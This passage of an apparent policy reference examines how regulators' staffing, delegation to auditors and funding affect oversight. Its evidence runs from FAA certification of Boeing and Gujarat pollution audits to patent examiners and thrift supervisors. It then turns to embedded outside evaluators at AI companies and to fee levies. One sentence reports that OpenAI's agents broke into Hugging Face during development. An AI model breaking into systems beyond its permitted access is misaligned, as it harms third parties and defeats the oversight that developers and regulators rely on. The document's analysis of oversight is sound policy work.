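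These inquiries do not show that delegation always makes flying dangerous. The Department of Transportation inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and manufacturers' employees did much of the checking during that time. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 people with public employees would also cost $300 million a year for that company alone, at the $200,000 a year that California's DMV estimated for an engineer. The FAA might not be able to hire that many people.

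Congress kept the system but tightened it. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, penalizes managers who interfere with the members' work, and strengthens staffing in the office that oversees Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by 2025, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. The 2020 law also set up an expert panel on delegated certification, which made 53 recommendations in February 2024, including 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

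In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) reports that from 2021 to 2023 the FAA carried out more than its minimum number of audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and at Boeing's suppliers, yet quality problems persisted. The inspector general doubted that such audits could establish whether Boeing was following the rules, and called the FAA's policy inadequate for such a large and complex manufacturer. An agency can evidently exceed its minimum number of audits without examining any one part of a factory closely enough.

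By then the FAA had taken back one of Boeing's delegated powers, the right to issue the final certificates for finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The inspector general urged it to set measurable criteria before returning that power, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. On 29 September the FAA returned part of it. Boeing employees and FAA inspectors began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, and were still doing so at the start of 2026. The FAA argued that its inspectors could spend the time they saved on watching production. This is a reasonable use of delegation, because an inspector on the factory floor can catch a badly fitted part before other parts cover it up. But the benefit depends on the FAA keeping the inspectors once they have less paperwork to do.

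### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor does not report to the company's managers, but the company can hire a different auditor next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must pay for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor measures the pollution from the factory's chimneys and drains and reports the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

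The experiment covered 473 factories. A random 240 of them carried on as before, choosing an auditor and negotiating a fee. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed several things together:

- The organisers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent teams went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a backcheck.
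- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while backchecks put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. An auditor who invents a result has good reason to choose such a number, since it passes without looking too good to be true.

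The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 6%. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, greatly understates this difference by describing false reports as 80% more likely when the factory chose the auditor. They were nearly five times as likely. Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

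Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a factory in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of the others. The improvement was modest, but only the audits had changed. Factory managers presumably expected the regulator to act on a bad report, since it could order a plant to close. Accurate audits would have given them much less reason to clean up if the regulator had never punished anyone.

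Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The extra pay for accuracy started a year after the rest, which gives some clue to its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the backchecks really happened. An understaffed agency would especially like to know whether the cheap parts work alone. Assigning auditors at random costs almost nothing and a central pool needs only a few administrators, but backchecks require skilled people to travel to the factory and measure again. I suspect that the backchecks caused much of the effect, because a randomly assigned auditor who faces no check can still save money by staying at home and making up the numbers.

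The result also comes from a field where the truth is fairly easy to measure, since two competent teams who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. An agency would find it much harder to prove that an auditor had been too generous about a self-driving car's safety case, because two competent engineers who read it may honestly disagree. Tests of AI models fall somewhere in between. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test on the same model, but cannot repeat a judgement about how the company would respond to a warning. The Gujarat team ran a separate experiment on extra inspections by the regulator's own staff.

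### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI models have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which runs such tests, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July at a much earlier stage of development, so no test of the final version could have caught the problem. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hoped to become one, so it had an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound and also applies to government testers.

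On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets if published, but evaluators can examine it privately and publish their conclusions. The company wants evaluators who hold none of its shares and do not depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

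The EU's AI Office could assign about seven people to each of the five leading developers if it spent half its enforcement time on those companies.

METR had already started a more limited assessment in August, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, a little over half a staff-year in total, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

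Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but outsiders still cannot tell whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

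In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. An evaluator afraid of annoying Anthropic would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December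 and pointed out that Anthropic could give a committee secret material without publishing it.

Byrne's argument is the better one, at least in principle. Anthropic objects to rivals reading the evidence, but they could not read a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. The AI Office may be in a stronger position than a parliamentary committee, because it can demand documents and has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. But it would have to connect the demand to one of the company's duties under the AI Act, and it would need staff who could understand the answer.

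OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings. The table compares the terms of two of these projects with those of METR's assessment at Anthropic.

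| Project | Time | What the company provides | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Free use of models; no payment | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Tools and computing | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
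| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Computing, equipment and workspace; no payment | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. But Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each evaluator and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

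Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also credits OpenAI for choosing capable evaluators when nobody was forcing it to give them access.

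METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they evaluate, which partly addresses the problem that corrupted the Gujarat audits. They do not lose a fee if they publish bad news, but they could lose the access they need for their next report, and no other company can offer it. The right to publish a developer's refusals helps, since a developer that shuts out a critic then faces publicity. Both groups are nonprofits that must raise money for salaries elsewhere, so how much they can check depends on their donors' budgets instead of a legislature's.

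### When a developer can say no

Government institutes without legal powers have the same weakness. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Although the institute has a large staff, it did not test the model before release.

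Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review advanced models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the British institute did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model. Voluntary access therefore depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. Losing access because a company disliked the institute's findings would be a sign of industry pressure, but in this case the request came from the White House.

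The interruption seems to have been short. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). Neither statement gives Britain a way to prevent another interruption.

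Voluntary access let the UK start testing in 2023 without waiting for a law, and companies may speak more openly to a body that cannot fine them. But on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident and whether ministers were considering new legal requirements, in her letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A legal right of access looks like the natural next step for the UK, because the institute already has the people to use it.

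### The staff an agency still needs

Delegation saves an agency a lot of work, but not all of it. The invented agency from the start of this reference has 20 reviewers, who supply 18,000 hours a year, but needs 50 to review all 30 of its applications at 1,500 hours each. If outside auditors reviewed all 30, the agency could fully repeat six of those audits, chosen at random, in 9,000 hours. That would leave 9,000 hours, or 300 per application, for reading the auditors' reports and asking questions. The 20 reviewers could then cover every application and have a one in five chance of catching any particular false audit.

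If legislators notice how much the auditors are doing and cut the agency to eight reviewers, the reviewers will have 7,200 hours between them. If they repeat four audits, they will have only 40 hours for each application, and the chance that an audit is repeated will fall to about 13%. The penalty needed to deter an auditor who would lose $200,000 by reporting honestly will then rise from $1 million to $1.5 million. Losing a licence might cost a large audit firm that much, but a small one can simply close.

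The same arithmetic suggests that the FAA team that oversaw Boeing was far too small. To repeat a fifth of the work of 1,500 people, it would have needed about 300 staff, not 45. At $200,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, a fifth of the cost of replacing Boeing's unit altogether. The FAA could manage with fewer if it concentrated on parts that are new or whose failure could bring down the aircraft. MCAS would have met both criteria. But someone at the FAA has to understand a design well enough to pick those parts without relying entirely on the manufacturer.

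An agency that relies on companies and their auditors still has to compete for specialists. It needs fewer of them, but they have to be about as good as the people they check. Repeating some of the audits also keeps the agency's specialists in practice. A reviewer who has spent years only reading other people's test results will probably struggle to run a test or to notice that the company left one out.

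## What changes when a regulator gains or loses staff or time

An agency's budget history alone cannot show that a staff shortage weakened its oversight. A president who wants lighter regulation may cut the agency's staff and also tell its managers to open fewer cases. Staff numbers and investigations then fall together, even if the instruction alone would have caused the whole drop in investigations. This may be part of what happened at NHTSA in 2025.

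Staffing figures can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a regulator sends most of its examiners to the weakest banks, the banks with the most examiners will fail most often, even though the examiners did not cause the failures. Legislators create the same false impression when they add inspectors after a disaster.

Researchers therefore look for cases where staff, time or funding changed for reasons largely unrelated to the companies under review or to anyone's view of regulation. The study linking FDA staffing to faster drug approval falls somewhat short of this standard, because Congress may have funded more reviewers in years when it was also pressing for speed. Studies that use an office move, a promotion schedule, a fee change or a randomised experiment come closer.

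### Savings banks with almost no supervisors

In the early 1980s twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised many of America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. The ninth district's bank, in Little Rock, covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In 1983 the national board voted to move it to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach by air. The bank moved within months and offered small relocation packages. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, and only two were field supervisors, for almost 500 thrifts.

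Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure the effect of supervisors' work. Their journal article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions. The people who resigned were supervisors, who judged the quality of a thrift's loans and pressed its directors to correct problems. Examiners, a separate group employed from Washington, checked the accounts but could not demand changes. Far fewer examiners left, but the disruption still cut examinations in the district by 28%, while the national average held steady. The 28% figure understates the loss, because many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days.

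The rules stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere that had identical capital requirements and lending limits. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had recently allowed thrifts to put more money into riskier property, such as offices and building projects. After the move, the share of assets in these investments rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts had capital of only about 3.5% of their assets, so if an extra 7 points of risky loans lost half their value, an average thrift's capital would be wiped out.

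The thinly supervised thrifts also grew 15–21% more than the others in about two years. Their reported capital rose slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting methods that counted items such as goodwill as capital. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets.

Two comparisons suggest that the oil and property boom in Texas in these years does not explain the added risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the ninth district operated in the same local economy as the thrifts there but had a different supervisor, and they showed no similar change.

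In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners to the ninth district for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions increased by 76%, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Risky lending stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived. Oil prices also collapsed that winter, which would have discouraged building in Texas anyway, so the timing is weaker evidence of the extra staff's effect than it looks.

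To estimate the cost, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied the result to the ninth. They estimated that the probability of failure rose by 5 percentage points, which they translated into about 24 extra failures costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. To get 24 failures, the 5-point increase has to apply to almost all the district's 500 thrifts, but they had measured risk-taking only at the 170 or so with federal charters. For those alone, the increase implies eight or nine failures and a cost of about $1.9 billion. Employing the 37 lost staff for two years would have cost about $15 million, less than 1% of the lower figure, even at $200,000 a year each, which is far above 1983 salaries.

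The shortage also delayed the closure of thrifts that were already failing. Thrifts that failed in the ninth district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have had less capital than the rules required a year before they failed. An insolvent thrift that stays open can keep making bad loans, and the insurance fund later covers the losses.

Politics probably prolonged the shortage, though it did not cause the resignations. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff cuts, in line with President Reagan's wish for a smaller government, and the bank needed an exemption to recruit more examiners.

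A regulator also needs the will to act on what its staff find. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examines differences in supervisors' strictness, rather than their numbers, during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Supervisors in general foresaw most bank failures. Stricter ones made banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends, and they closed failing banks sooner. This reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund, but the banks also lent less. A lenient regulator with plenty of staff might therefore see a failure coming and still let the bank stay open.

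### Patent examiners with half the time

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The US Patent Office gives examiners an average of 19 hours per application and cuts an examiner's allowance by 10–15% with each promotion. An examiner at the top of the usual career ladder gets about half as many hours as a beginner for the same kind of application.

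Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. They compared each examiner before and after promotion to avoid confusing the effect of time with differences between lenient and strict examiners. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner does not normally start to receive better inventions.

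The table shows the time allowance for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the share of applications granted across all fields. The lower estimates control separately for an examiner's years of experience.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with GS-7, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.6 to 3.8 |
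| GS-11 | 35.1 | +3.3 to 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +4.9 to 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +6.6 to 14.8 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +8.4 to 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +10.3 to 18.6 |

Patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time because the law presumes that an application deserves one. To refuse it, the examiner has to find a reason and write it down. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one must grant the patent.

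Examiners also searched less. On issued patents, they supplied an average of 55% of the citations to earlier inventions and publications, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 2 to 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of their reasons for refusal. It is the most time-consuming objection because an examiner usually has to piece it together from several older documents.

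Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners were right to grant more patents by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application and use similar standards. When a GS-14 examiner had granted the American patent, both foreign offices were 7 percentage points less likely to grant one than when a GS-7 examiner had. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but an American examiner's promotion gives them no reason to make more, so the gap suggests that senior examiners granted more patents they should have refused.

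The two highest promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a superior's approval, which might make them less careful. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such right. Within each of the higher grades, grant rates eventually fell as examiners gained experience, then jumped again at the next promotion. A sudden loss of hours would produce that pattern, but growing laziness would not.

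Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if all examiners had the hours a GS-7 examiner gets. On a fixed budget, the queue would also grow, so good inventions would wait longer for protection. They calculated that the savings from fewer lawsuits over bad patents would more than cover the pay of the extra examiners needed to prevent the delay.

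### An office that earns more by saying yes

In 1991 fees rose from about half of the Patent Office's funding to nearly all of it. Its examination fees cover less than a third of what examination costs. Most of the rest comes from fees that the office collects only if it grants the patent, first at grant and then at renewal after four, eight and twelve years. The FDA, by contrast, keeps a drug company's application fee whether or not it approves the drug.

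Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, reasoned that if this arrangement influenced decisions, the effect should be largest where granting a patent brings in the most money. Large companies pay twice the fees of small ones, and after 1991 their grant rate rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to that of small applicants. The grant rate also rose by 6.8 points in the quarter of technologies whose owners renewed their patents most often, relative to the quarter whose owners renewed least. Neither gap in grant rates had been widening before 1991.

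Both gaps were larger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman compared the fees the office could expect from granted patents with the cost of examining its backlog. When that ratio was a quarter below its average, large companies' advantage was about 4 points greater. Until 2003, Congress also kept part of the fees or limited how much the office could spend, so an extra grant was worth less to the office. Their estimates imply that large companies' advantage was about 3 points in those years and 12 afterwards. The office's finances were also stronger for much of the earlier period, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

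The pattern suggests that officials wanted to do the job properly but leaned toward granting patents when they could not otherwise pay for the work. An office that wanted the biggest possible budget would have favoured profitable patents in good years as well as bad. The study contains no evidence that big companies asked for special treatment, though an outsider who saw the agency favouring them might call it captured. The result for the public is much the same whether the cause is capture or a shortage of money.

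The comparison measures only differences between groups of applicants, so if the fees also made examiners more lenient toward small companies, the total effect would be larger than 6.4 points. Congress halved those companies' fees to help them, but may have made their applications less attractive to the office. Wasserman has since proposed to the Senate that the office charge the full cost of an examination in advance and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. That would remove part of the office's financial incentive to grant patents, though the renewal fees would remain.

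### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat's pollution board did not inspect many plants as often as its own rules required, so a shortage of inspectors seemed an obvious explanation for the state's dirty factories. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board on a second experiment, separate from the one on auditors. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random within that group. The sample had 960 plants, according to the project page of the same name from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

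The plants chosen for the programme were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But they obeyed the limits only slightly more often, and inspectors found no more plants emitting over five times the limit among them than among the others, according to an earlier version of the article (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014).

Before the experiment, officials already chose to inspect the plants that worried them most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra inspections, assigned at random, therefore went mostly to plants with less pollution to clean up.

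Suppose a board has 100 inspections a year for 100 plants, and uses 60 of them on the ten plants it suspects most. If it gets another 100 and must spread them evenly, each of those ten plants goes from six inspections to seven, and the other 90 new inspections go to plants the board had less reason to inspect. Doubling the total therefore increases inspections of the most suspect plants by only a sixth.

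Using a statistical model of how plants and officials behave, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Penalties probably mattered too. The board largely reserved costly ones for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit could receive a citation and carry on much as before.

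More inspectors may still be useful. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, so it cannot show what the board would have achieved by choosing the plants itself. The next plants it chose would presumably have been dirtier than average, though not as dirty as those it was already visiting ten times a year. But the board's choices were far from perfect, since Duflo and colleagues also found that it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would help it find the heavy polluters it had missed. In the audit experiment, more honest readings reduced emissions without any increase in the board's own inspections.

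### Why staff mattered more in Little Rock than in Gujarat

Little Rock lost nearly all its supervisors, including those who would have visited the worst thrifts, whereas the board in Gujarat was already visiting the plants it most suspected. An agency normally assigns its first inspectors to the cases that look most dangerous, so each additional inspector tends to find less. Cutting staff from 48 to 11 therefore does far more harm than raising it from 48 to 85 would do good. For the same reason, poor results from extra inspections are weak evidence that an agency can safely lose the inspectors it has.

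Patent examiners must decide every application, so they cannot concentrate on the suspicious ones in the same way. When they have less time, nearly every review gets weaker, and because the presumption favours the applicant, they grant more patents. The California DMV is in a similar position when it reads a safety case. Where the applicant has the burden of proof, as a drug company does, a shortage of time can instead lead to delays or refusals.

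More capacity is therefore most likely to make oversight stricter when dangerous cases are not being examined properly, staff can choose where to spend the extra time, and a serious finding has consequences for the company. If an agency's income rises when it approves more applications, easier approvals may offset part of the benefit of a fee-funded budget. A legislature can't determine from these studies how many staff are enough, but together they make it hard to argue that staff shortages merely reflect a lack of political will. In Little Rock and at the Patent Office, companies got away with more when the people checking them had less time, even though the law stayed the same.

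### Five developers instead of 500 thrifts

Perhaps five companies develop the most advanced AI models, and all are well known, so an AI regulator doesn't face Gujarat's problem of finding the worst plants among hundreds. Extra staff would mostly let it review those few companies more closely. The nearest evidence is from large banks. American supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each region, so a bank that ranks near the top in its region gets more attention than a bank of similar size that ranks lower in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks and finds that those with more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, with no lower growth or profits. If AI companies respond in the same way, closer supervision need not slow them down much.

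A regulator also has to choose where to look within each company. A developer may have several models in training, some used only by its own staff, and each could be dangerous in different ways. A regulator that spends new money running the same standard tests on every release may repeat the mistake of the random inspections, producing more reports but few new discoveries. Experienced testers who can follow up on a suspicion would probably find more, if the company has to answer their questions.

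The patent result is a more direct warning for the EU's AI Office. Developers don't need the office's permission to release a model, so the office has to find grounds for action and defend them. If its evaluators run out of time, the model stays on the market, just as a patent application is granted when the examiner doesn't refute it.

Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI. Bank supervisors already knew that building loans were riskier than home mortgages, and years before the move to Dallas their rules had required more than twice as much capital behind them. AI testers have no measure of danger nearly as well established, so an extra hour of their time may reveal less. Thrift owners also had an unusually strong reason to take risks when nobody was watching, because the deposits they gambled with were insured. AI developers are tempted instead to release a model before their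 rivals do, and no study has measured how they behave when supervision suddenly stops.

Such a study would be difficult. Frakes and Wasserman could detect a change of a few percentage points because they had a million decisions to compare. A regulator overseeing five developers and a few dozen releases a year could lose half its testers without any visible change in the statistics until a model it had not examined properly caused serious harm.

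It would also have trouble replacing those testers quickly. The ninth district could borrow 250 people from eleven other offices that did the same job under the same rules. The AI Office has no similar offices to borrow from. The UK institute's testers work for another government and have their own models to test.

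## Ways to fund AI oversight that match its duties

An AI regulator that has to recruit its own staff needs an income that rises when legislators or companies give it more work. A yearly appropriation often does not, and a flat permit fee like California's hardly rises at all. Levies and hourly fees can match the workload better, though both have had problems in practice.

### The EU's levy on very large platforms

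The Digital Services Act requires online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission supervises these services and charges their providers for this supervision. Under the Commission's fee regulation, officials estimate the next year's costs, divide them by the number of services to get a basic amount, and adjust that amount for each service's number of users. The fee cannot exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023).

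Suppose supervision costs €50 million and there are 25 services. The basic amount is €2 million, and a service with twice the average number of users owes about €4 million. If its provider made a profit of €6 billion the year before, the cap lowers the fee to €3 million. A provider that made a loss pays nothing.

If the workload grows, the Commission can forecast a higher cost and charge providers higher fees without a new law. It may spend the money only on this supervision, so the team doesn't compete for it with other EU programmes, whereas California's vehicle permit office competes with the Highway Patrol for funding. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the fees charged in 2025, for work in 2026, at €54.8 million, all paid on time.

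The Commission has had more difficulty spending the money. For 2025 it forecast costs of €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, partly because 80 recruits arrived later than planned. The unspent €15.7 million counts towards the estimate for 2027. Like the FDA under the 2025 hiring pause, the Commission had collected fees for people it did not yet employ. Even so, it put about 138 staff-years into supervising 24 services, or nearly six per service. That year it sent more than 80 requests for information and imposed its first fine under the Act, on X.

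The levy's other weakness is legal. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The judges accepted that both companies had to pay, but they objected that the Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to each company's bill, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). They said such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member countries can block.

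No settled method has replaced the annulled one. The court kept the 2023 fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt a lawful method. The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*). The TikTok judgment is also under appeal, so the 12 months have not begun. By March 2026 there were eleven court cases about the fees, including new ones from Amazon and Zalando. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that in August the disputes were still pending and there was still no clear method for counting users.

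Meta and TikTok also complained that profitable firms bear the cost while loss-making rivals with many users are exempt, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. This matters more for AI because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and very capable models years before it makes a profit.

### Could the AI Office charge a levy?

The AI Office cannot charge developers of general-purpose models a similar fee under current law. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent article for these developers, so EU legislators would have to add one. They have not made such fees standard in technology law. For example, the Commission had no plans for a fee under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No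 Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

The platform levy already applies to one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. If OpenAI makes a profit, it will help pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the Commission can't spend that money on testing OpenAI's models under the AI Act. The Commission even pays for some of its Digital Services Act work from the general budget, because the fee covers only certain tasks.

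An AI levy would have to raise about €49 million a year to fund the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended, if their costs matched the platform team's. A staff-year on that team cost €153,000 on average in 2025, and the Commission spent about as much again on contractors, computing and other running costs. Split among five leading developers, the levy would come to nearly €10 million each. Under a cap of 0.05% of net income, a developer would need a net income of almost €20 billion before the Commission could charge it that much. A cap based on revenue would suit AI better, because the Commission could still charge a large company that makes a loss.

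### New York's office and its bill to developers

New York has gone further than the EU by writing a levy into its law on advanced AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The levy and the heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

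A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, runs the scheme. Large developers must register with DIGIT, publish a safety framework and send DIGIT a confidential quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer but may choose whether to read those from the public, which gives it some protection against receiving more complaints than it can handle.

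New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill with the final text, charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The department sets the amount, and the act neither caps the levy nor requires a yearly vote on it. If DIGIT uses its power to require more reports, developers therefore pay for the staff to read them. The same department already charges New York's banks and insurers for their supervision in much the same way.

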